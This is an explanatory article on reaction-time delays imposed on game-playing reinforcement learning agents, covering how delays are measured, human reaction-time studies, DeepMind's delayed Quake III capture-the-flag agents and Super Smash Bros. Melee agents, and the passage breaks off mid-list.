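# Reaction-time delays on game-playing agents and whether their superhuman advantage survives

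## How a reaction-time delay is imposed and measured

A reaction-time delay is a lag that researchers add between an event in a game and the earliest moment a game-playing agent can respond to it. An agent is a program that reads the state of a game and chooses what its character does next. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program plays a very large number of games and its choices shift toward those that earned more reward.

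Video games advance in frames, which are single updates of the game. Many run at 60 frames a second, so each frame lasts about 17 milliseconds (ms). An agent that reads each frame and responds on the next therefore has a reaction time of about 17 ms. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) compares this with roughly 250 ms, or 15 frames, for an average person responding to something they see. In a fast fighting game, a gap that size can decide a match before strategy matters.

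Slowing an agent's reactions may not make the contest even. Agents trained with a delay of about a quarter of a second still beat strong players at the shooter Quake III, but the delayed agents that Firoiu and colleagues built for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee lost to a top professional.

### Why people slow agents down

One reason to impose a delay is to make matches against humans fair. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes matches between agents and professional players of the online fighting game Blade & Soul. The developers gave their agents an average delay of 230 ms, which they took to be the average reaction time of the game's professionals. They also gave both sides the same character class and skills, so that neither could win by having a stronger character.

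A second motive is scientific. Firoiu and colleagues wanted to compare how well machines and people process information, and a win based on reflexes is little evidence of that. They also hoped that human limits would push agents toward strategies that people find interesting and can relate to. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) likewise lists excessive reaction speed among the things that make an agent's play look artificial, and an enforced reaction time as a popular remedy.

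The size of the delay can change how the agents play. *FootsiesGym* (2026), which presents a simplified fighting game for research, reports that with no delay, each agent only reacts to what the other does. As the delay grows, more attacks become too fast to react to, so the agents have to predict them. At very long delays, play is close to random.

A delay removes one source of advantage, but training still rewards the agent for winning by any remaining means. Canaan and colleagues divide the fairness of a human–machine match into seven dimensions: what each side perceives, how it can act, how much it has practised, what compiled knowledge it has, how much computing power it has, whether emotion affects it, and how much common sense it brings from outside the game. Reaction speed and precision both fall under how a player can act, and a delay does not limit precision.

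A delay also doesn't reduce how often an agent acts. Firoiu and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses on every second frame performs 1,800 actions a minute, whereas top professionals at the strategy game StarCraft rarely exceed 400. With a quarter-second delay, that agent still performs 1,800 actions a minute, each a quarter of a second late. Canaan and colleagues also cite an observation by the AI researcher Mike Cook that agents playing Dota 2 with a supposedly human reaction time of 200 ms still interrupted spells in ways that looked impossible for a person. They conclude that no completely fair comparison exists, short of a machine that is essentially a flesh-and-blood human, but they don't think this makes the contests worthless. It does mean that the claim "we slowed it to human speed" covers only reaction time.

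### Where the lag comes from

An observation delay shows the agent an old state of the game. With a 15-frame delay, the agent at frame 115 has to act on frame 100. With an action delay, the agent sees the current frame, but the game executes its chosen action later. Firoiu and colleagues implemented their action delay as a queue of *d* actions. Each new action joins the back of the queue and the action at the front goes to the game, so every action takes effect *d* decisions late.

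For a given total lag, the two methods are nearly equivalent, provided the agent has a record of its own recent actions. Either way, the character's action at frame 115 is based on the game state at frame 100. Firoiu and colleagues give the agent the queue of pending actions along with the game state, so it has full information about the moves it is committed to but none about what the opponent will do in the meantime. Anticipation, which has its own mathematical theory, means choosing an action for the state expected when the action takes effect instead of the state last seen.

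Then there is frame skip, the number of frames between one decision of the agent and the next. If an agent decides on every third frame, an event can fall just after a decision and wait two frames for the next one. With a frame skip of *f*, the average wait is (*f* − 1)/2 frames. Firoiu and colleagues count their delay *d* in decisions, so the average lag in frames is:

*d* × *f* + (*f* − 1)/2

An agent with a delay of four decisions and a frame skip of three is therefore 13 frames behind on average, or 217 ms.

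The same quoted delay can mean quite different lags, depending on whether it counts game frames or agent steps, which can each span several frames. At 60 frames per second, a delay of 5 frames is 83 ms. A delay of 5 steps is 250 ms in the Melee experiments of Firoiu and colleagues, which use a frame skip of three, and 333 ms in their Atari experiments, which use a frame skip of four. *FootsiesGym* avoids the ambiguity by stating action delay in game frames and requiring it to be a whole multiple of the frame skip.

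Finally, the computer needs time to work out its move. During training the game can simply wait for the agent, but in a live match against a person it can't. One of the agents that Firoiu and colleagues tried, with a delay of nine decisions and a frame skip of two, computed too slowly to keep up with the running game and so could not play people at all. (It simulated the game forward through every delayed decision, so a longer delay meant more to compute.)

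A hypothetical agent playing at 60 frames a second shows how the parts of the delay add up. It has an observation delay of six frames, a frame skip of three, a computing time of 8 ms and an action delay of six frames. It chooses an action only on frames whose number is divisible by three. The opponent starts an attack at frame 100.

| Frame | Time since the attack began | What happens |
|---|---|---|
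| 100 | 0 ms | The opponent starts the attack |
| 106 | 100 ms | The picture of frame 100 reaches the agent |
| 108 | 133 ms | The agent's next decision falls due |
| 109 | 150 ms | The choice to block is ready, having missed frame 108 by 8 ms |
| 115 | 250 ms | The game executes the block |

If the attack had started at frame 99, the agent would not have had to wait for its next decision and would have blocked after 13 frames. If it had started at frame 101, the block would have taken 14. The agent therefore reacts in 217, 233 or 250 ms, depending on when the attack starts relative to its decisions, with an average of 233 ms. Its action delay alone is 100 ms, and adding the observation delay gives 200 ms, so both figures understate the lag an opponent would face.

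FightingICE, a fighting game that a laboratory at Ritsumeikan University in Japan developed for competitions between programs, has a delay built into its rules. Under a "special rule" in its *Rules of the game*, the information that the game sends to the agents arrives 15 frames late. According to Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Rolling Horizon Evolution Algorithm with Opponent Model Learning*, the purpose is to simulate human reaction delay. Their own entry, which took second place in 2019, searches for good sequences of actions while a small neural network predicts the opponent's next move. It has to finish each search within a single frame, 16.67 ms, so they limited the search to seven candidate sequences of four actions each. This limit on computing time makes the planning shallower but does not add to the delay.

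The FightingICE rule also had gaps. To encourage agents that play from screen images, the organisers offered them a way to avoid the delay. From July 2019 the software also passed every agent one flag, isControl, without delay. According to the DareFightingICE Competition, as the contest is now called, agents in its AI track have had access only to sound data since 2022. A delay of this kind applies to a particular channel of information, so it limits an agent only to the extent that the agent relies on that channel.

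### How fast people react

Psychologists distinguish simple reactions, where a person waits for one signal and makes one response, from choice reactions, where the person must first choose among several responses. The familiar figure of 250 ms is for simple reactions.

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The adults averaged 231 ms, or 213 ms after subtracting the 18 ms added by the monitor and mouse. The youngest group, aged 18 to 24, averaged 218 ms, or 200 ms after the same correction. Other large studies that Woods and colleagues compared had averages from 233 to 397 ms. They suspect that slow equipment explains part of the spread, since computers can add up to 100 ms to a measured reaction.

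An agent's delay should arguably match the uncorrected reaction time if the human opponent plays through a monitor and a mouse while the agent reads the game's data directly. The delay also has to account for movement, because an agent has no button to press. Woods and colleagues estimate that people need about 131 ms to detect the signal and spend most of the remaining time pressing the button.

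Firoiu and colleagues treat 12 frames, or 200 ms, as the shortest delay plausible for a human. In the figures above, 200 ms is the corrected average for people in their late teens and early twenties, so for the simplest reactions it looks closer to typical than to the minimum.

Choice reactions are much slower. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, tested 1,466 people from the same New Zealand group, who pressed one button for a blue letter P and another for letters that differed from it in colour, shape or both. They averaged 550 ms overall, and those aged 18 to 24 averaged about 475 ms. Easier choices take less time. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, young adults who only had to match a left or right arrow averaged 365 ms, although the test allowed no answer slower than 500 ms, which must lower the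 average somewhat.

Trained players react faster than novices, but the size of the gap is uncertain. *Biomarkers of professional cybersportsmen* (Gostilovich, Kotliar Shapirov et al., 2023) compared ten members of a competitive team at the shooter Counter-Strike with ten novices. On a simple reaction test with a mouse, the competitive players averaged 219 ms and the novices 271 ms. When both groups had to click left for a red circle and right for a blue one, the averages rose to 332 and 396 ms, with no significant difference in accuracy. On the keyboard test, the gap was only 25 ms. Some of the difference may be due to equipment, because all the competitive players had brought their own mouse and keyboard and none of the novices had.

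Szabo, Stoian and colleagues (2026), in *Psychomotor Performance in Esports Players*, similarly found that 35 people who played League of Legends for at least 20 hours a week were 45 to 48 ms faster than 36 controls in simple reaction time. The tests ran in a web browser on unrecorded hardware, and there is no evidence that the players were professionals. Neither comparison can show whether gaming improves reaction time or people with faster reactions are more likely to take up gaming.

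A constant delay of 250 ms can be slightly too long to match human reactions at one moment in a match and far too short at the next. When a player is waiting for one particular attack with a finger already on the block button, the task is close to a simple reaction, and a competitive player at 219 ms would be about two frames quicker than the agent. If the opponent might do either of two things, each with its own answer, the agent is five frames quicker, because the competitive Counter-Strike players needed 332 ms for a choice like that. With a harder discrimination, such as the letters, the agent's lead over a young adult grows to around 225 ms. The agent's delay stays the same however many possibilities there are. In FightingICE, it is 15 frames even though an agent may have up to 56 actions to choose from.

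Visual reaction times also describe some moments in a game poorly. People respond somewhat faster to sound, and Firoiu and colleagues note that professional Melee players sometimes listen for a cue instead of watching for one. A player who has guessed right may also act before there is anything to react to. Woods and colleagues discarded simple responses faster than 110 ms as false alarms, which is sensible in a laboratory, but in a game an early block still counts even if it was a lucky guess.

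Human reaction times also vary from one attempt to the next, whereas an imposed delay is often constant. In the tests by Woods and colleagues, the standard deviation of a single person's reaction times was 40 ms for the simple test and 162 ms for the choice test. The delay of the hypothetical agent above varies only because of its frame skip, and by at most two frames.

A fixed delay also changes which attacks an agent can block. Suppose, for simplicity, that a person's reaction times follow a bell curve with an average of 250 ms and a standard deviation of 40 ms. This person blocks in time on about 60 percent of attempts against an attack that leaves 260 ms to respond, and about 40 percent against one that leaves 240 ms. An agent with a fixed delay of 250 ms has the same average reaction time, but it can block the first attack every time and can block the second only by predicting it. Training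 gives the agent every opportunity to exploit this sharp cutoff. The agent also never misses a block because of an unusually slow reaction.

### Remaining and shifted advantages

It makes a large difference whether the delay is present during training or added afterward, because the agent can adapt its play only to a delay it trained with.

Suppose an agent learns without any delay to block every attack on sight, then has to play with a delay of 15 frames. If it blocks too late and starts losing, this shows that the finished agent depended on immediate control. It doesn't show how well an agent could play with the delay, because some of the damage comes from mistiming that further training might fix. If the agent still wins, the result is more informative, because its remaining advantage cannot be an adaptation to the delay.

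Training an agent with the delay shows how strong it can become at human speed, or at least how strong the training method can make it. But it also produces a different agent, one whose play developed under the delay and may rely on things that the undelayed agent hardly used.

A delayed agent can therefore have two kinds of advantage over humans: a remaining advantage, which it had before the delay and keeps under it, and a shifted advantage, which appears or grows because it learned under the delay. If the delay is added after training, the agent can show only remaining advantages, because it has learned nothing since. An agent trained with the delay can show both kinds, which look alike to an observer.

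Telling them apart requires a control, which is the same agent trained and tested in the same way but without the delay. Firoiu and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on six Atari games, training agents with delays from zero to five decisions. Scores fell as the delay grew in every game except Ms. Pacman, where results were mixed. The DareFightingICE Competition has offered researchers a version of its game with undelayed information, which would allow the same comparison.

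The Atari results show that delay hurts performance. But a score or a win rate combines everything an agent does into one number, so it cannot show whether the agents made up part of the loss by relying more on another skill. That requires measuring the skills separately.

Suppose people hit with 50 percent of their shots in a shooting game, and an agent that learned under a delay hits with 70 percent. If its undelayed control also hits with 70 percent, the agent's better aim is a remaining advantage. If the control hits with 55 percent, the advantage is a shifted one, because most of it appeared under the delay. If the control hits with 85 percent, the delay has worsened the agent's aim, but the agent still aims better than people do. The delayed agent might win the same share of its matches in all three cases.

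Even then, the comparison can mislead, because the agents' hit rates may differ with the shots they take. An undelayed agent may fight at close range, where it can rely on its reflexes, while the delayed agent hangs back and takes longer shots, which may be easier or harder. A convincing test would put the delayed agent, its control and human players in the same situations and measure the same skill in each.

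## Quake III agents trained with a quarter-second delay

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents with no reaction-time delay that beat experienced human players at a team version of the 1999 shooter Quake III Arena. It later trained others that saw the game 267 ms late, and no group of people won more than 30 percent of its games against them. DeepMind found that the undelayed agents shot much faster and more accurately than people, but what it published about the delayed agents suggests a different explanation for their success.

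### How the agents learned to play

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the undelayed agents, called For The Win. The agents play capture the flag, in which two teams each have a flag at their base. A player scores a capture by touching the flag at the opposing base, carrying it home and running into their own team's flag, which must be at its base at the time. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

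Players can also tag opponents with a gadget that works like one of Quake's guns. A tagged player drops any flag they were carrying and returns to base after a short wait. If the flag's owners touch it, it returns to their base at once, but until then the other team can pick it up again. Tagging scores nothing by itself, but it stops opponents from scoring and clears the way for teammates.

The agents see the game from their character's point of view, in an image of 84 by 84 pixels. They get no map and no list of where the other players are. Fifteen times a second, an agent picks one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging, and the game repeats that choice for four frames. The map layout changes from game to game, so memorising one map doesn't help.

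Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents that played with and against each other. An agent could learn very little from a win or a loss about which of its 4,500 actions in the match mattered. Each agent therefore had its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. An agent that did too badly against another received a copy of the better agent's network and reward table, with occasional random changes. Over time, the population learned how to play and how much each event should count.

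Each agent trained for about 450,000 games. At five minutes a game, that is more than four years of continuous play, and a reaction-time delay does not offset this advantage in practice time.

Forty people with experience of first-person games then played in a tournament with and against the agents. They played in teams of two, with randomly chosen partners and opponents, on maps that were new to everyone. Nobody told them which other players were agents, and they could not talk to each other. On average, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed teams won 5 percent of the time.

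### Tagging without a delay

Jaderberg and colleagues compared how people and undelayed agents tagged opponents. To measure response times, the researchers had both play against scripted opponents on indoor maps and timed responses from when an opponent first appeared in view. These times cover only opponents at close range, within 1.5 of the game's map units.

| Measure | Undelayed agents | People |
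|---|---|---|
| Share of valid tag attempts that succeeded | 80% | 48% |
| Average time from seeing an opponent to attempting a tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time from seeing an opponent to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Share of tags made from more than 5 map units away | 0.5% | 17% |

People needed 559 ms for the same task, more than twice the agents' 258 ms. That is the fair comparison, even though 258 ms looks like an ordinary human reaction time, because the figure covers much more than a reaction. Before attempting a tag, a player must have the opponent within a narrow cone at the centre of the screen, which took up to 200 ms on average for both agents and humans. Some of that time depends on which way the player was moving when the opponent appeared.

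The agents' successful tags came sooner, on average, than their attempts. In any one encounter, a tag can't succeed before the player attempts one, so the two averages must cover different sets of encounters. Presumably the agents' slower attempts failed more often. For people, the average rises from 559 ms for attempts to 627 ms for successful tags, as one would expect if they often missed and had to try again.

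Even before any delay was added, the agents' advantage in tagging was limited to close range, and people did better at long range. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that this may be because people had a sharper picture and finer controls. The agents' image covered a 90-degree field of view at roughly one pixel per degree, so a distant opponent might occupy only a pixel or two. The agents could also turn by only two amounts in each direction, which made it hard to line up a small target.

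Fast reactions alone did not make an agent strong. The researchers also trained simpler agents that received the same images and chose actions equally often. The best of these, which learned from a fixed scheme of points instead of evolving its own, never reached the level of the strong human players. The strong human players were not significantly faster than the average ones either. However, stronger agents generally responded faster than weaker ones, so speed may still have contributed to their strength.

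### Impairing the finished agents

Jaderberg and colleagues interfered with trained agents' tagging to find out how much the agents depended on it. The agents played against pairs of Bot 3, a scripted bot at the middle of five skill levels.

One test lowered the agents' accuracy by discarding some of their tags. With their normal accuracy of 80 percent, the agents won nearly every match. At 40 percent, which is below the human level of 48 percent, they still won 90 percent of their matches. At about human accuracy, the agents beat the bots more often than people did.

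In the same test, agents tagging at human accuracy led the bots by about as many flags, on average, as people did. Much of the agents' usual lead had evidently depended on accurate tagging, though it was large enough that they could lose a good part of it and still win. Flag play and tagging are therefore not independent skills, because an agent that tags well has fewer opponents in its way.

The other test slowed the agents' tagging. The researchers discarded a random share of the agents' tag actions, so that agents often had to try again, and measured how long a successful tag took. Agents normally took an average of 233 ms. Raising that average to 375 ms did not affect their chance of winning, but at 448 ms their chance of winning fell to 85 percent. People took 627 ms, so even the slowest agents tagged much faster than people did.

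This test did not impose a real reaction-time delay. Suppose the game discards half of an agent's tag actions and the agent tries again at every decision. Half of its tags then happen immediately, a quarter happen 67 ms late, an eighth 133 ms late, and so on, for an average delay of 67 ms. A true 67 ms delay would make every tag late, and the agent would have to aim using an old picture. In the test, the agents always saw the current state of the game. They could also turn, dodge and grab a dropped flag as fast as before, because the handicap affected only tagging.

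Bot 3 was also slow to shoot back, so an agent that tagged late would lose less against it than against a faster opponent. In the game's settings, bots' reaction times range from 0 for the fastest to 5 for the slowest, and Bot 3's is 3. Its aiming skill is half the maximum.

Winning nearly every match can also hide a considerable loss of skill. Jaderberg and colleagues measured skill with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one team's rating exceeds the other's by *D* points, its chance of winning is:

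1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A team that is 800 points ahead wins 99 percent of its matches. If a handicap cuts that lead by 200 points, the team still wins 97 percent, a difference that would be easy to miss. A team that wins 85 percent of its matches is only about 300 points ahead. The agents may therefore have become steadily worse as their tagging slowed, with the decline visible only once their lead was small enough.

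The test can also understate the agents' ability because, as Jaderberg and colleagues point out, results without retraining give only a lower bound on what the agents could achieve.

### Training agents with the delay

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a post on DeepMind's website, describes a different experiment, in which the researchers trained new agents with an observation delay of 267 ms and had them play against people. The post appeared when *Science* published the peer-reviewed account of the project, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019).

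| | Impaired agents (2018) | Delayed agents (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| When the limit applied | After training | During training and matches |
| What the limit did | Discarded some tag actions | Showed the agent the game 267 ms late |
| What it affected | Tagging only | Every response to what the agent sees |
| Opponents | Scripted Bot 3 pairs | People |
| Result | No loss of wins up to a 375 ms average tag time, 85% wins at 448 ms | People won 12 to 30% of games |

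An agent that performs 4,500 actions in five minutes acts 15 times a second, or once every 67 ms. The 267 ms delay spans four decisions, or 16 frames. An average of 1.5 more frames pass between an event and the agent's next decision, which brings the average lag to 17.5 frames, or 292 ms. That is somewhat slower than a typical human response to a single expected signal, but faster than most human responses that require choosing between several options.

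Adding the 267 ms delay to the undelayed agents' times gives a rough idea of how quickly the delayed agents might tag. They would attempt a tag 258 + 267 = 525 ms after an opponent appeared, close to the human average of 559 ms. Successful tags would take 233 + 267 = 500 ms, still 127 ms faster than people.

These sums are rough estimates because they assume that the delay changes only the timing. The delayed agents learned to play from scratch, and they may approach corners differently or choose different fights. An agent that expects an opponent to come through a doorway can turn toward it in advance and respond faster than the sum suggests. If the agent aims badly because it sees the game late, it may need several attempts and take longer.

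The delay makes aiming difficult. If an opponent crosses the screen at 45 degrees a second, they move 12 degrees in 267 ms, so an agent that aims where it sees them will miss. The agent also makes several more decisions before it sees the result of its own turn, and it can easily turn too far unless it takes them into account.

The undelayed agents' design already had features that could help an agent cope with a delay. At every decision, the network received the agent's previous action, and its memory could keep track of earlier ones. One part of the network updated at every decision, and a slower part updated once every 5 to 20 decisions. Training rewarded the slow part for predicting what the fast part would represent until the slow part's next update. Those predictions reached between a third of a second and 1.3 seconds ahead, further than a delay of four decisions. If the delayed agents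 had the same design, they could have learned to anticipate without a component built for that purpose, such as the one some delayed Melee agents use to predict the present state of the game.

The delayed agents beat people convincingly. Jaderberg and colleagues report that intermediate players won 12 percent of their games against them and strong players 21 percent. A group the post calls "exploitability testers", presumably people looking for weaknesses in the agents' play, won 30 percent.

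The post doesn't give the number of draws, so the agents may not have won the other 79 percent of games when the human win rate was 21 percent. It also omits the total number of games and the make-up of the teams. A chart in the post shows separate counts of delayed agents' actions as teammates and as opponents, so at least some people had an agent on their side. The win rates may therefore partly reflect how well those agents played.

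This makes it hard to tell how much the delay weakened the agents. In the 2018 tournament, teams of one person and one undelayed agent won only 5 percent of their games against two undelayed agents. If the teams in 2019 were similar, people did noticeably better against the delayed agents, which would mean the delay took away part of the agents' advantage. But the two sets of matches may have differed in other ways, including who the human players were.

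### Whether the tagging advantage survived

The 80 percent shooting accuracy comes from the undelayed agents, and the 267 ms lag from the delayed ones. A common account combines the two, claiming that the agents shot better than people even after DeepMind slowed them to human speed. Game Developer, a news site for the games industry, mixed up the experiments in a similar way. It reported that agents with inputs "slowed to human levels" had beaten people by an average of 16 captures, but that margin comes from the undelayed agents' tournament.

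Jaderberg and colleagues counted how often players tagged opponents and how often they captured, picked up and recovered flags. Delayed agents and people made similar numbers of tags, and the researchers conclude that the agents had no advantage in this respect. This suggests that the common account is wrong, at least about the number of tags. The agents did perform more flag actions than people.

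Similar numbers of tags don't imply similar accuracy. Suppose an agent and a person each tag 20 opponents in a match. If the agent hits with 80 percent of its attempts and the person with 48 percent, the agent needed 25 attempts and the person about 42. The agent may have attempted fewer tags because it spent more time carrying flags. The totals would also match if the agent's accuracy had fallen to 48 percent and it had also made about 42 attempts.

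The post doesn't report the delayed agents' accuracy or response times, so it doesn't establish whether they were better shots than people. The number of tags also depends on how often players meet. A team that constantly runs into the opposing base meets more opponents than one that waits at home, so its players can tag more people without being better at tagging.

It is unclear whether the delay reduced the number of tags. The 2018 preprint describes the undelayed agents' accuracy and speed but does not report how many opponents they tagged per game against people. If they tagged far more often than people did, the delay probably removed that advantage. If they made about as many tags as people, as the delayed agents did, the delay may have changed little, and the agents' superior aim may never have produced more tags.

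Tags also vary in value. Tagging an opponent who is about to score makes them drop the flag and may stop the attack, while tagging someone in an empty corridor achieves much less. Two teams with equal tag totals can therefore benefit from them very differently, and a delayed agent might make up for slower shooting by being in the right place. Checking this would require counting tags on flag carriers separately, and the reward tables already treat those tags as a separate event.

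### How two testers beat the undelayed agents

Jaderberg and colleagues also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a pair of undelayed agents. The testers played as a team and could talk freely, unlike the people in the tournament. They started on one particularly complex map that the agents had not trained on.

After six hours of practice and experimentation, the testers won consistently. They had played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred and mapped them, then coordinated their attacks to capture flags while staying off those routes. The agents were no longer learning, so they kept using the same routes however often this made them lose.

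The researchers then changed the map for every game, as in training. The testers could not find a strategy that worked consistently. After twelve hours of practice, they won only 25 percent of the games and drew 6.3 percent. IEEE Spectrum notes that the Science paper leaves out the testers' success on the fixed map, but DeepMind described it in a supplementary document for the press.

The agents on the fixed map had neither an added delay nor impaired aim, so they presumably responded to a nearby opponent in about half the time a person needs. The testers still beat them by giving them fewer chances to use this advantage.

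The difference between the two tests also helps explain why the agents usually won. The testers could talk to each other in both, and by the end of the second they had more experience of the agents, but in the first they didn't know the map. In a five-minute game on an unfamiliar map, people have to find the bases and the routes between them during the match, which the agents had done hundreds of thousands of times. That advantage disappeared when people had six hours to learn one map.

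The testers' results are not a reliable measure of the delay's effect. Testers won 25 percent of their games against undelayed agents on changing maps and 30 percent against delayed ones, which would suggest that a quarter-second delay weakened the agents only slightly. But DeepMind's post does not make clear whether these were the same people under the same conditions, and the samples may be tiny. Four wins and one draw in 16 games would give exactly the percentages in the 2018 preprint. If there were only 16 games, the testers' true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 52 percent. A larger sample could produce the same percentages, but even with a hundred games in each test, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

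### Whether the flag advantage remained or shifted

The delayed agents captured, picked up and recovered more flags than people did. At least part of this lead probably survived the delay, because the undelayed agents were far ahead of people in captures.

Another test in the 2018 preprint supports this. Pairs of undelayed agents played without opponents and only had to fetch flags as often as possible, a variant they had not trained for. They averaged 37 flags per match, compared with 14 for the scripted bots. Aim and quick responses to opponents didn't help with nobody to tag, so the agents must have been better at finding their way and dividing up the work. Agents without the slow part of the network averaged only 23, which suggests that much of the skill came from memory and coordination over longer periods.

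These skills should tolerate a delay well. At 37 flags in five minutes, a pair of agents scores about every eight seconds, so each agent needs about 16 seconds per flag. An agent that remembers where the enemy base is can start running there just as well with a picture that is a quarter of a second old. It may take some corners badly, but it can keep moving while the information arrives instead of waiting 267 ms before each step.

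But the delay could also have made the agents better at flag play. The agents' rewards for game events evolved during training according to what won matches. In the undelayed population, the reward for picking up a flag shrank and the reward for tagging an opponent doubled. If tagging is harder with a delay, the delayed population might have settled on a lower reward for it and a higher one for carrying or defending flags. The delayed agents would then have practised those flag skills more, and part of their advantage over people would have shifted from tagging to flag play.

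Some of the extra flag actions may also reflect dropped flags rather than better play, since someone has to pick up each dropped flag or return it to base. A team that keeps losing the flag halfway home may record more pick-ups than one that carries it straight home, and more recoveries if its opponents keep dropping flags too. Captures are a better measure of success, but they also depend on tagging, as the agents with artificially lowered accuracy showed.

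Control agents without the delay would help separate these possibilities if they played the same people on the same maps, with teams made up in the same way. If they captured fewer flags than the delayed agents and relied more on tagging, the delay would have shifted some of the agents' advantage from tagging to capturing flags. The 2018 agents are only a partial substitute because the published results do not compare their flag actions with those of the delayed agents under matched conditions.

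The matches without opponents would be an even cleaner test, because differences in tagging could not affect the score. Jaderberg and colleagues published no human result for them, so we don't know how far ahead of people even the undelayed agents are at fetching flags. Running delayed agents, their control and pairs of people through the same maps would show this. Comparing the reward tables of the two sets of agents would then show whether the delay had changed which events the population learned to reward. If the delayed agents had a higher reward for flag actions and also fetched more flags, that would be good evidence that the advantage had shifted.

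## Super Smash Bros. Melee agents that predict the present

In Quake III, an agent that shoots no better than a person can still win by carrying flags. Super Smash Bros. Melee, a 2001 fighting game for the Nintendo GameCube, gives an agent fewer ways to win without fighting. Two characters fight on a stage, each trying to knock the other out of bounds. Hits raise a character's damage counter, and the higher the counter, the farther the next hit sends that character. In tournaments, the first player to four knockouts wins the game.

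In 2017, a Melee agent that reacted almost instantly outscored ten ranked players. A year later, agents with a delay of about 200 ms lost to a top professional, though learning to predict the state in which their actions would take effect improved their play. Newer agents play with even longer delays and are much stronger, but their published results come from matches against other programs.

### The agent that reacted in two frames

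*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes an agent that learned by playing against old versions of itself. It read each character's position, velocity and current move from the game's memory rather than from the screen. On every second frame, it chose one of 54 combinations of stick position and button. It gained a point for each knockout it scored, lost a point for each one it suffered, and received much smaller rewards and penalties for damage. It played only as Captain Falcon and only on one stage.

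After the agent had trained for two weeks, the researchers took it to two major tournaments and let professionals play it. The researchers list results against ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. The agent scored more knockouts than it suffered against each of them, 65 to 36 in total. One player, Gravy, lost 8–5 and called the agent "definitely godlike" in Quartz's *A Super Smash Bros playing AI has taught itself how to stomp*.

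Firoiu and colleagues say the main criticism of their work is the agent's reaction time of two frames, or 33 ms. They respond that Captain Falcon is perhaps the popular character least able to exploit fast reactions, because his attacks take around 15 frames, or a quarter of a second, to become active.

But this argument covers only the agent's own attacks. The human players also used Captain Falcon, so their attacks were just as slow. An agent that notices a 15-frame attack after two frames has 13 frames left to respond, while a person with a reaction time of 250 ms has none. So the choice of character may have weakened the agent's attack but made its defence much easier.

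The agent could be beaten despite its fast reactions. One player found that if he crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent didn't attack and eventually fell off the other side. The researchers suspected that it had never encountered such odd behaviour in training, where it played only against copies of itself. The weakness seemed to disappear in later agents that trained against several different characters.

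The same team also trained agents with an action delay, giving them the last few frames and the actions they had chosen on each. These agents were still fairly strong with a delay of two or four frames, but their performance fell sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 167 ms. Those delays are still shorter than human reaction times, so on these results an agent slowed to human speed would have been much weaker than the one that played the professionals.

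Firoiu and colleagues doubted that slower reactions alone caused the drop. A delay also puts more time between a decision and its reward, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which decisions helped. If they were right, part of the drop came from the training method, and a better method could recover some of the lost strength without shortening the delay.

### The mathematics of delayed decisions

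Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a game is a Markov decision process, meaning that its current state contains everything an agent needs to judge its options. An action delay breaks this assumption because the actions already in the queue will change the state before the agent's next choice takes effect.

Suppose a character stands on a line and can step left, stay put or step right. The agent's actions take effect two decisions late, and it currently sees the character at position 5. When its next action takes effect, the character will be at position 7 if the two actions it has already chosen are both steps to the right, or at position 3 if both are steps to the left, so the agent can't choose sensibly from the position it sees alone.

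Giving the agent the queue along with the last state solves this in principle. There are 3 × 3 = 9 possible queues for each position, so a line with 10 positions now has 90 distinct situations instead of 10. In general, if *S* is the set of game states, *A* the set of actions and *d* the delay in decisions, the number of situations is:

|*S*| × |*A*|^*d*

The 2017 agent has 54 actions, so a delay of six decisions splits each game state into 54^6, or about 25 billion, situations. Firoiu and colleagues cite 2008 work by Walsh and colleagues, who showed that this growth makes the simple approach intractable.

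A neural network doesn't have to visit all 25 billion queues, because it can generalise from one queue to similar ones. But it still has to learn what each queue will do to the character. The setup doesn't include this information, so the network has to learn it from wins and losses while also learning how to fight.

The task is much harder in Melee than in walking along a line. A character's animation state, which records whether it is jumping, running, stunned or performing a particular attack, can take more than 300 values, and the same button can have a different effect in each. Small errors in position also matter because they can change whether an attack hits.

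The opponent can also disrupt actions the agent has already queued. If the agent queues a jump followed by an attack but is hit first, its character may be stunned when those actions arrive, making the plan useless.

### How much standard agents lost

In 2018, Firoiu and colleagues tested how well IMPALA, a standard reinforcement learning method, handled the problems that delay causes. They trained agents on Atari games for 200 million frames each, and most of the agents scored worse as the delay grew.

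The agents received the queue of waiting actions, so they had the information they needed to account for their earlier choices. They still did badly, which suggests that much of the problem lay in learning to use that information. The Atari tests compare agents only with each other, so they don't show whether any agent kept an advantage over people.

In a similar test in Melee, agents trained for one day against the game's built-in opponent at its hardest setting, with delays of zero, one, two, four or five decisions, each lasting 50 ms. Agents with longer delays learned more slowly and were earning much lower rewards when training ended. Because training lasted only a day, it is difficult to tell whether the delayed agents had reached their limit or needed more time.

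### Rolling the game forward

People also have to act on information that is slightly out of date. Firoiu and colleagues took their solution from the psychology of perception, which suggests that the brain constantly anticipates the near future. In the flash-lag effect, for example, people see a moving object further along its path than it is. Such anticipation would help explain how people return a tennis serve despite their slow reactions.

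The researchers gave their agents a predictive model, a neural network that takes a state of the game and an action and estimates the next state. With a delay of three decisions, it works like this:

1. At decision 100, the agent sees the current state. The actions it chose at decisions 97, 98 and 99 are still waiting in the queue.
2. The model combines the current state with the action from decision 97 and predicts the state at decision 101.
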